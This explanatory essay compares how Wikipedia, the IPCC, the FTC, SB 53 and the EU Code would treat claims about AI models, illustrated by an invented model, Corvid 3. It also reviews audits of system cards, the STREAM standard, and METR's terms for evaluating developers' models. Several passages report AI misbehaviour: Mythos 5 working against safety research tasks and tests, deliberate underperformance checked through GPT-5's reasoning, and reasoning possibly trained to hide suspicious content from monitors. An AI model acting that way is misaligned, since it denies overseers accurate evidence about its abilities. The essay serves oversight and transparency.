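Wikipedia's editors can cite a source that is behind a paywall or held in a single archive, because someone could in principle check it. They can't cite a confidential file, because the policy allows only material that its owner has made available to the public in some form. An editor may cite a newspaper report on the day it appears, though an exceptional claim needs several high-quality sources. Editors should be wary of a surprising claim that mainstream sources haven't covered, or a disputed one that comes only from people with an interest in it.

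The IPCC is more permissive about unpublished evidence than Wikipedia. Authors may use it if they can justify doing so and send a full copy to the unit that supports their team. Reviewers can ask to see the copy, so they can check the evidence even though ordinary readers can't. The IPCC's secretariat keeps the copy after publication in case someone alleges an error.

Very recent evidence is less likely to be included in an IPCC report, because each report has a cut-off date for literature and the draft must then go through review. Experts normally get eight weeks for the first review, and at least six. A second review by governments and experts takes at least eight weeks, as does the governments' review of the summary for policymakers. Together, these reviews take at least 22 weeks unless the panel decides otherwise. New findings then have to wait for the next report, because the procedure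 for correcting errors covers only mistakes the authors could have avoided with the information they had when they wrote.

A five-month delay is tolerable in a field where the main conclusions change slowly, but it is much harder to accept for frontier models. GPT-6 Astra's record on ARC-AGI-3, for example, lasted less than three months.

The *International AI Safety Report* had the same problem. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In roughly the year between them, according to Bengio and colleagues, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete went from those that take a human under 10 minutes to those that take about half an hour. A policymaker who relied on the first edition towards the end of that period would have underestimated the length of these tasks by a factor of about three. The team added shorter Key Updates between editions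 because a yearly report could not keep pace. These reduce the delay, but they can't cover a model released last week unless an update happens to be due.

Under the FTC's rule, a company has to have evidence for a claim before it makes the claim. A firm that advertises first and tests afterwards has broken the law even if the tests prove it right. The commission may still consider the later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, whether the firm's earlier evidence was good enough, and how broad an order to impose. The evidence doesn't have to become public. The FTC asks companies for it privately, and said in its policy statement that it would rarely announce such an investigation before it ended.

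SB 53 and the EU Code likewise let officials see more than the public does. Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Large developers also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Signatories of the EU Code must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their safety framework, which describes how they manage risk, within five business days of confirming it.

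### What happens to a claim without support

On Wikipedia, any editor may remove an unsourced claim, and it should stay out until someone supplies a source. The editor can instead leave it in place for a while with a "citation needed" tag. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, disliked seeing such tags on rumours, and wrote in 2006 that unsourced information "should be removed, aggressively, unless it can be sourced". The policy is milder, except for unsourced contentious claims about living people, which editors should delete at once. Once someone has supplied a source in good faith, an editor who wants to remove the claim has to explain what is wrong with it.

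IPCC authors and reviewers should catch unsupported claims before publication. If someone finds an error later, the IPCC can publish a correction. If the people responsible can't agree on a correction, the IPCC chair signs a "Contested Erratum", which describes the alleged error and leaves the question for a later assessment.

An advertiser that makes a claim without a reasonable basis for it violates the Federal Trade Commission Act. But the FTC has some discretion, and it considers bringing a case often inappropriate once later evidence has shown that the claim is true.

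The penalties under SB 53 are modest for large developers. A violation can cost one up to $1 million, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. Lawmakers amended the bill to reduce the maximum from $10 million and add the good-faith exception, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the fine applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company could therefore violate the ban without facing this fine.

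The European Commission can ask for information, demand access to a model or order its recall. A signatory can't rely on the Code as a complete defence, because following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

### One sentence under each rule

Applied to "Corvid 3 cannot break into a company network without human help", the rules give these results:

| Rule | What happens to the sentence | Wording that could stand |
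|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | An editor can delete it, since the evidence doesn't directly support it | "Halden reported that Corvid 3 failed all 20 attempts to break into a simulated company network", preferably citing a newspaper |
| *International AI Safety Report* | The writers decide; it has to wait for the next edition or Key Update | "In the developer's own tests, Corvid 3 did not break into a simulated company network" |
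| IPCC | The authors should reject it; after the cut-off date, even a narrower version has to wait | "In 20 tests by the developer, Corvid 3 did not break into a simulated network (limited evidence)" |
| FTC | Halden probably can't advertise it on the strength of 20 attempts | "Corvid 3 failed all 20 attempts in our simulated test", if the rest of the advertisement doesn't imply more |
| SB 53 | It may stand if Halden made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time | The original sentence, though Halden would take a greater risk by repeating it after the blog post |
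| EU Code | Halden may publish it, but it is too broad to serve as a finding of the risk assessment | A statement that gives the harness and computing power, and takes the blog post into account |

Lawyers and editors could dispute some of these results. The FTC result would depend on expert opinion about how many attempts are enough, and a Wikipedia editor might object that even the narrower sentence is too flattering to Halden. If the researcher is an established expert, the editor could put her result beside Halden's, which would inform readers much better.

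In most rows, the remaining wording reports a test or attributes a result without making a general claim about the model. This is an improvement, but it also makes the sentence much easier to support. "Halden reported that Corvid 3 failed all 20 attempts" would be true even if the model could break into many networks, so a reader learns little from it about whether the model is dangerous.

### The case for strict rules

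A strict sourcing rule lets an editor remove a rumour without disproving it. If someone writes that Corvid 3 shut down a hospital, and no reliable source has reported it, the editor can remove the claim without knowing anything about hospitals or language models. This matters a great deal on Wikipedia, where articles rely on published sources because readers can't judge the editors' own knowledge.

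Strict rules also restrain marketing. The FTC reasons that anyone who makes an objective claim implies that they have grounds for it, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had none. Because companies must have the evidence in advance, Halden can't announce that its model is safe and look for support only after someone complains.

The third benefit is a check on the writer's own inferences. Someone who reads that Corvid 3 failed 20 times and writes that it "cannot" succeed has claimed more than Halden's test showed. Wikipedia's rule prohibits this because the source doesn't contain the claim. But the rule would allow the same claim if Halden had made the mistake first and a newspaper had repeated it. An editor could also accurately cite many of the sweeping abstracts in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit for claims that go well beyond the experiments.

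### The advantage of publishing first

The main objection to strict sourcing is that it favours whoever publishes first, which for a new model is usually the developer. SB 53 reinforces this by requiring a transparency report by release day. Until independent studies appear, writers who must cite a source will mostly cite the developer.

Wikipedia's preference for independent sources is of limited help here, because newspapers that repeat Halden's figure don't test it again. The IPCC's rules would do worse, since they could admit Halden's 20 failures but exclude the researcher's two successes, which are the main reason to doubt the developer.

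Leaving out both results would be more even-handed, but Halden's customers could still read its system card, while anyone who relied on the encyclopedia would find no warning. An outright ban on blogs seems too crude here. Wikipedia's exception for established experts is better, though it doesn't cover a capable newcomer whose test is sound.

Rules for developers can backfire by discouraging them from publishing. In *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online discussion of the law, critics worried that a ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The worry has some merit for interviews and blog posts, where a company can say nothing, but less for system cards, because SB 53 requires large developers to include risk summaries and its good-faith exception protects honest mistakes.

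Strict sourcing rules also apply equally to warnings and reassurances. Without a good enough source, both "Corvid 3 can break into a network" and "Corvid 3 cannot" must be removed. This may suit an encyclopedia better than a safety assessment, where missing a real danger can be much worse than investigating a false one. The EU Code explicitly adopts the precautionary principle where scientific data are too scarce for a complete assessment. Signatories must also keep monitoring their models after release and test them more thoroughly when the results warrant it. Under the Code, two break-ins reported on a blog could be a good reason for Halden to rerun its test with a better harness, long before anyone could cite them in an IPCC report.

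## Whether the published sources support the claims

A writer can cite a genuine document accurately and still leave a claim unsupported if the document lacks the necessary evidence. OpenAI's system card for its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex discusses closed environments for running code and ways to stop the model from destroying data. But OpenAI did not clearly test whether the model stays within the limits a user sets or pauses for approval when it should, as the research centre GovAI points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*. The card therefore doesn't support a claim that the model stays within those limits.

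Other citations support a narrower claim than the one they accompany. The claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" appears to cover all of MATH, a large collection of competition problems. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel et al., 2026) traced the score to the company Artificial Analysis, which reported it for MATH-500, a selection of 500 of those problems.

### Two audits of published claims

Two audits at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to measure how common such problems are. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests many models on the same benchmarks. Using a three-point scale designed to fit the policy framework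 of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Mahule found 38.1% of the claims well supported, 41.8% in between and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, and asked whether someone could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Thirteen of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable under a six-field rubric for reproducibility. The others mostly failed because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test, or outsiders lacked access to something needed to repeat it.

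The audits behind the 38.1% and 21% figures covered different documents and asked different questions, so comparing the figures doesn't show that frontier developers support their claims less well than others do. For example, if a developer describes a private test in detail, including its size, settings and results, a rater could reasonably call a claim about the result well supported. The claim would still fail Chaudhury's test, because nobody outside the company has the questions.

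The figures are also less precise than they look. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims. This is almost exactly what the textbook formula gives for 412 unrelated claims:

0.381 ± 1.96 × √(0.381 × 0.619 / 412) ≈ 0.381 ± 0.047

The claims are related, however, because they come from only 92 documents, and a developer who documents one test carelessly will often document the next one carelessly too. If the correlation between claims in the same document were 0.3, the interval would widen to about 31% to 45%. Chaudhury's sample is much smaller, at 61 claims, and Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. Even if those claims were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 13% to 33%.

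Each audit also has a single listed author, and deciding whether a document supports a claim takes some judgement. Unless a second person rates the same claims, nobody can tell how much either percentage depends on one rater's standards. The comparison between types of claim in Mahule's audit is more trustworthy than the overall level, because a rater who is too strict will probably be too strict with every type. Safety claims therefore seem likely to have weaker support than the others in that sample, even if 26.3% is wrong by a fair amount.

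### Results without an explanation

One reason safety claims are poorly supported may be that they need an extra step. A developer can support "the model scored 60%" by describing the test, but to support "the model is safe" it also has to explain why 60% is low enough. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website about developers' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually left out this explanation.

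His clearest examples concern biological weapons. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but had not reached that point. It reported four biology tests of its model o3, which matched or clearly beat human experts on three and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test would soon stop being useful. These results don't prove that o3 was dangerous, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, but they don't rule out the danger, and OpenAI did not explain what other evidence did.

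Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help people past the main obstacles to making such weapons. The results it shared came from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4 below the level that would have required stronger safeguards, and repeatedly noted that the model was less capable than Claude Opus 4. Stein-Perlman objected that a model less capable than a possibly dangerous one can still be dangerous.

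The reports on hacking had similar gaps. OpenAI considered its models safe partly because they did not do well enough at professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Yet its Deep Research system solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI did not state what score would have worried it. For one set of three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had generally done better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already succeeded on two. Stein-Perlman accepted that Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, though the company gave no thresholds either.

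He also thought that poor elicitation, meaning a failure to get a model to show all it can do, often made the scores too low. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models, although Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%.

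A score can also depend on how many attempts the tester allows. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, and later about 0.72 after recalculating it to give the model several attempts. For example, a model that passes a task on 10% of independent attempts would pass at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The higher one is more relevant when a user can easily recognise a good answer, for instance by checking whether a program runs.

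Stein-Perlman admits that he cherry-picked his examples of poor elicitation, because developers publish too little for a systematic study. The examples show that scores can be much too low, but not how often this happens. His complaint about missing explanations is stronger, since anyone can check the reports, but a company may have had good unpublished reasons for its conclusion. One reader replied that developers are right to demand very high scores before they call a model dangerous, because tests don't require the long memory and continuous learning that practical work does. This may be true, but a developer that relies on this argument should make it in its report. Stein-Perlman thought it would be easy for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, whereas better elicitation and real accountability would be harder.

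### What had changed by 2026

In 2026 the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to its report, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's own testing software and methods or on a great deal of computing power, and others on configurations that customers could not select. CAISS found similar practices across the industry.

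Reed and colleagues compared three developers' reports in 2025 and had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic included unfavourable results from the UK's AI Security Institute. CAISS found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which happens when a model has trained on the questions used to test it. However, Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data.

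Readers could still draw the wrong conclusion. The British institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, actively working against attempts to test its behaviour. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in text the model reads, and at handling risks of self-harm. Anthropic reported all this, but CAISS considered the disclosure too quiet beneath a reassuring headline. OpenAI documented comparable setbacks for GPT-5.5.

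Here the detailed results undermined the headline, which is different from the problem Stein-Perlman described, where readers in 2025 got the results without the reasoning. To Anthropic's credit, it published the results itself, so an attentive reader could find them. The size of the change is hard to interpret from the ratio alone, since "seven times more likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%.

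CAISS also criticised a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. There may be good security reasons for this, but it can mislead outside testers as well as customers. A researcher who got a lower score than Anthropic might not know whether the published result was wrong or the safeguard had interfered. When CAISS published its analysis, outside testers could not repeat any of the tests, because the US government had barred foreigners from using the two models and Anthropic had shut them down for everyone to comply.

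### STREAM and the reports it was tried on

Several groups have written standards that would make such reports easier to check. The closest to Stein-Perlman's complaint is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It sets out 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, test construction, elicitation, the model's results, a baseline for comparison, and interpretation.

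Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a stricter version worth a full point. For example, a developer gets half a point for stating whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. To get the full point, the developer must give the score ranges, justify them, and say whether it chose them before the test. A low score on an easy test can rule out an ability, because a model that had it would have done better. But a high score usually doesn't show whether the model has the ability, so a developer who still thinks the model is safe needs other evidence.

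Everything has to be in one document. Even if a benchmark's designers published human experts' scores, the developer must repeat them in its own report to get credit. The developer may leave out sensitive details if it confirms that it gave them to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and that body vouches for them.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, probably because some are alternatives to each other. At least one of the three reports met 16 of these at least partly, and eight fully. The best-documented test in each report met fewer than 16, with 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

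No developer met any of the other seven criteria, even partly. They gave no example questions or full details of elicitation, and they did not say concretely what results would have changed their conclusions. On the last point, OpenAI does have internal thresholds of this kind, and Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole rather than follow a fixed rule, but they still think it should publish an indicative, revisable set of results that would raise its estimate of the risk.

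The omissions affect what readers conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and that comparison shows modest progress. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison favors the model.) OpenAI tested o3 and its older model o1 on multiple-choice questions about virology experiments, each with one correct option, and both models scored 59%. The designers of the test recommend a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct option. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format did not show.

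All three reports appeared before STREAM, so the developers could not have been following it. Reed and colleagues deliberately picked unusually detailed reports, so the average developer probably did worse. All three assessors had helped to write STREAM, and they concede that reasonable people could score the reports differently. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and invited objections before they finalized the scores.

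McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the work of reporting. They provide a three-page template and found that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria. The testing itself can be much more expensive. One of their example answers describes a baseline from 15 experts who had up to eight hours each at $200 an hour, or up to $24,000 before bonuses. Under STREAM, a developer can instead explain why there is no human baseline and provide another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for developers and outside reviewers, and Reed and colleagues used it as reviewers. A good score alone should not reassure anyone, because STREAM grades only the reporting, and a developer could earn every point by completely describing a bad test.

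### Standards for papers, auditors and benchmark scores

Most people who test models work outside the companies that develop them and study topics other than weapons. For them, Gringras and Salahshoor offer VERSIO-AI, the 13-item checklist from their study of lag. Researchers who follow it report the configuration they tested, so readers can tell whether "the chatbot failed" refers to the best available model or a cheap one with reasoning switched off.

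Medicine already has reporting standards for trials and prediction models that involve AI, including TRIPOD-LLM, which has 19 main items and 50 subitems. None of these standards fits the most common kind of study, in which researchers put questions to an existing model. Gringras and Salahshoor intend VERSIO-AI as a small addition to the medical standards and a standalone checklist for all other studies. Completing it takes little work if the researchers recorded their settings at the time, but someone who used a consumer chatbot two years ago may be unable to reconstruct them. The version in the study, 1.2, is a candidate that was open to comment for 60 days. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to enforce the checklist, and funders to make it a condition of grants and provide access to the models. The checklist can't show whether an unreported setting would have changed the result.

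Readers of an outside test also have to decide how much to trust the tester. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) asks auditors to report who they are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Auditors should give their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout. These details help a reader see, for example, whether a clean result came from a thorough search or from a hurried test of a model with its safeguards switched on.

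Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025 on these nine points, from 0 for no information to 2 for full information. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and worst on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Only three of the 20 contained anything on that subject, and only seven contained anything on access. The 0.15 is a little unfair because many of the reports came from developers that had tested their own models, so it is less clear that there was an auditor to choose. But the scoring was generous on review, where a report could get full marks by openly stating and justifying that nobody had reviewed the work.

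A developer can add the information in an audit card to its system card instead of publishing a separate document. This takes little extra work, though some details, such as payment, may be commercially sensitive. Google DeepMind's four reports in the sample scored from 0.56 to 1.44, so the company could use its best report as a model for the others.

All these standards rely on someone to fill in a form, and Ghosh and colleagues note that developers and researchers have seldom kept doing so. Their Evaluation Cards instead use software to collect what is already public about benchmarks, test runs and models, match different names for the same model, and assemble a record of each score. The record shows who reported the score, which settings are missing and whether other testers got the same result. It also traces the score to the exact part of the benchmark and the scoring rule behind it,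 which revealed the MATH example.

The site covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test is missing. Where a developer and an outsider both reported the same result, the outsiders supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and the developers never did. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party reported a score. Among the groups of scores from several organisations, 51.9% contained scores that disagreed by more than the 5% threshold that Ghosh and colleagues set.

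The 96.5% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the software can count a setting as missing when it was published only in a document outside the collection. Those cases need a different remedy from cases where nobody published the setting. The disagreements are harder to dismiss, but they come from the small minority of results that more than one organisation had reported, which may not be typical.

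The cards take developers almost no work because the site's maintainers collect the results. Thirty organisations have contributed results, and the site has separate views for researchers and policymakers. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group that runs the site, says anyone who finds a wrong number can report it with a source, and the site keeps a record of each correction.

Governments have also begun to offer guidance. ISED, the government department that includes Canada's AI Safety Institute, published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of a series by an international network of AI safety institutes. It proposes that every evaluator should at least state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. It covers any kind of test, but in much less detail than STREAM.

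The guidance is most useful on uncertainty. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar questions is 74% to 89%. For a model that answers 87 correctly, it is about 79% to 92%. The two scores are therefore very weak evidence that the second model is better, even if a writer cites them accurately. The overlap doesn't show that the models are equally good either. If both answered the same 100 questions, comparing their answers question by question might reveal a difference that isn't visible in the separate intervals.

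Calculating such an interval takes very little work. ISED suggests that the amount of disclosure should depend on how risky the model is, and warns that very rigid templates could encourage evaluators to game them. Its advice is for developers, governments and independent researchers, but it is a blog post and none of them has to follow it.

### A safety claim that meets STREAM

Suppose the system card for Corvid 3, a model from the imaginary developer Halden, says, "Our testing shows that Corvid 3 poses no significant biological risk." A reader can't check this claim. To meet the strictest of these standards, Halden could replace it with a report on a particular test. The table below outlines what that report would need to contain. Because the test is multiple-choice and has a human baseline, 20 of STREAM's 28 criteria apply. All the details are invented.

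| STREAM group | What Halden would publish | What a reader still could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The worry is that a small group without laboratory training could use the model to solve problems in work with a known virus. The test covers this skill because outside experts consider it a common obstacle, but it includes no weapons agents. A score below 45% is strong evidence that the model lacks the skill; a higher score calls for more tests. Halden set this threshold before it tested the model. It prints one question of typical difficulty with its answer, partly blacked out. | Whether the question is typical, and whether this skill is really what holds such groups back |
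| Construction | There are 200 questions, all of them used, with four options each and one point for the correct one. Two microbiologists from an outside firm wrote the answers. Two others checked them and removed disputed questions. | The remaining 199 questions and their answers |
| Elicitation | Halden tested a copy of Corvid 3 without safeguards, which scored within two points of the released version on ordinary biology questions. The copy refused nothing, so Halden made no attempt to get around refusals. It had web search and could reason for up to 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Halden prints the prompt and the sampling settings and describes how it developed them over two weeks. | Anything that requires the unreleased copy, including whether a better prompt would have raised its score |
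| Results | The average over ten runs was 35% (95% interval 29% to 42%), which shows typical performance. The best run, which shows what a persistent user might get, scored 39%. Without web search the average was 31%. | The individual answers, and whether Halden left out any runs |
| Baseline | Twenty biology students from three universities averaged 52% (95% interval 46% to 58%) on the same questions. They had eight hours and internet access but no AI, used about two minutes per question, and earned a bonus for high scores. | How hard the students tried, and how much they resemble the people Halden is worried about |
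| Interpretation | Halden concludes that Corvid 3 would not give novices significant help with this skill and needs only its standard safeguards. The test was the main evidence, and a review by outside experts was a minor part. A score of 45% or more would have changed the conclusion, and Halden had registered this with a government institute. Better tools might add five points within six months, and the next model may pass the threshold. The safety team had nine working days to consider the results. One member thought the test too narrow. | The experts' full review, the registered document unless the institute confirms it, and whether anyone else disagreed |

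In a summary, Halden could write: "Without safeguards, Corvid 3 averaged 35% on our 200-question test of laboratory problem-solving, below the 45% at which we had planned further tests." The new sentence is much narrower and no longer mentions biological risk in general. Critics of the original wording could only say that Halden had given no reasons, but they can now argue that 45% was too high, that the questions were too hard to rule anything out, or that the students were a poor comparison.

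The right-hand column would shrink if an independent body inspected the questions, the unreleased copy and the records of the runs. STREAM already allows for this where details are sensitive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes it on a larger scale, with independent experts reviewing developers' private evidence and publishing conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Readers would then have to trust the auditors instead of Halden, so they would need to know who chose and paid the auditors and how much access Halden gave them. Staufer and colleagues found that these two subjects were missing most often.

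## How evaluation reports use evidence they cannot publish

METR, the group that estimates time horizons, regularly sees material that AI developers won't publish and writes reports for people who can't see it. It takes no payment for this work, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and tokens to run them.

Readers have to take part of such a report on trust. How much trust is reasonable depends on what the company showed METR, what the company could remove from the text, and whether METR could mention the removals. These terms have varied considerably, even among METR's own reports.

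### From the agreement to the public text

The fullest account of the process comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents in-house.

An access agreement first sets out what the evaluator may later publish. Developers want outside testing partly as a check on themselves (OpenAI writes that it protects against "self-confirmation"), but they also want to keep their secrets. In the pilot, the companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could withdraw at any point before they approved the release of their confidential information.

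Each company then gave METR its most capable internal model, along with the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR could test the models itself, but for much of the rest it had to rely on what the companies told it.

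Next, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. Working in this order lets an evaluator reach a conclusion using all the evidence, then judge whether the public version still supports it. METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy a week before publication. The companies couldn't reject it, but METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

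The final text includes a redaction summary statement, a short note on whether a company removed material and whether the conclusions depend on it. In it, METR stated that no company had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

A statement that nothing was redacted from a review covers only the evaluator's own text, not the report under review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR on 20 October, state that Anthropic redacted nothing from their review. But Anthropic had redacted an entire incident from the risk report itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review of the same section by the company's own model, Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude's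 review rated the missing incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published a less specific version. Claude is not an independent reviewer, but Anthropic called the criticism fair.

Reviewers can check a company's redactions if they see both the redacted and unredacted versions of its report. Anthropic gave METR both versions in draft for its first report on sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also saw the full text of the report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and part of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the redactions for the public version.

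A company can also leave evidence out of its report from the start, so there is nothing to redact. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that the risk from automated AI research was low. It relied heavily on private test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, but published only summaries of the results. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in that section, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying evidence out. METR (2026) published both the original and updated reviews and explained the differences in an appendix, so readers can see what changed, which a redaction statement alone would not show.

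### The assurance checklist

Some of the confidential material consists of answers to questions. METR introduced an "assurance checklist" for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading.

An evaluator needs such answers because a test result can depend on facts about training that outsiders can't observe. METR used AI to read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence if the developer trained the model to keep such content out, and usually only the developer knows whether it did.

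An honest answer to that question makes the test more informative, but it is still the developer's own claim. A writer who reports that METR "verified" the answer presents that claim as METR's finding. It would be accurate to write that METR asked, OpenAI answered, and METR found the answers reassuring.

### How the terms changed

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of the report. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only for confidential information and trade secrets. It also says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

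The table compares these terms with those of three other METR reports.

| METR's report | What the company shared | Who could redact | Who could veto | What readers were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model's reasoning; answers to the assurance checklist | Not stated in the *Progress Report* | Not stated in the *Progress Report* | The answers increased METR's confidence in its results |
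| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Four companies' best internal models with raw reasoning; non-public information about capabilities, internal use and monitoring | Each company, for its own non-public information | Nobody, but a company could withdraw before it had approved any disclosure | No unmarked redaction was important to the conclusions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model and a "railfree" version, with raw reasoning; a guide to setting up the harness; answers to METR's questionnaire | OpenAI | OpenAI, for conclusions that depended on non-public information | OpenAI had to approve the text, but METR's conclusions did not change |
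| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | Anthropic, for any part | Anthropic, for the whole review | Anthropic had both powers but redacted nothing, and the conclusions did not change |

The terms did not improve steadily. In May, METR published a report that no company could veto, and a month later one that OpenAI could have blocked in part. The October review gave Anthropic the broadest veto. METR agreed to that review before Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future.

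A company's veto over publication matters even if the company doesn't use it. Readers see only the reports and passages that the company let through, and an evaluator may word a finding more gently if it knows that the company could block it. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, and nothing suggests otherwise, but readers can't check. METR warned that the public should not treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust oversight.

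METR published a general approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026. Under this approach, a developer can redact confidential facts, but METR has the right to disclose whether it did so and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states this right for the first such case.

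### What the pilot allowed companies to hide

METR openly acknowledged the weaknesses of the pilot behind the Frontier Risk Report. The most serious is that the agreed terms let companies withdraw without readers being told. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise, three have a serious problem, and two of those three withdraw after reading their private reports. The public report would then show a problem at one company in eight, when the true figure was three in ten. METR's summary doesn't say whether any company left the pilot. The report can therefore support claims about the four companies that stayed, but it is weaker evidence about the industry.

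METR marked a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It calls this a subjective judgement, and says that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. Removing supporting details makes a report less convincing but not misleading. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was relevant, and someone else might have judged differently. Companies could also have METR include facts about them without naming them.

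METR also left out some unflattering claims that it describes as neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Dropping such claims is reasonable, but METR may have been more lenient with flattering ones, since it says that its need for good relations with the companies affected such decisions. The same need made it reluctant to challenge redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the lack of a ranking doesn't imply that the four were equally safe.

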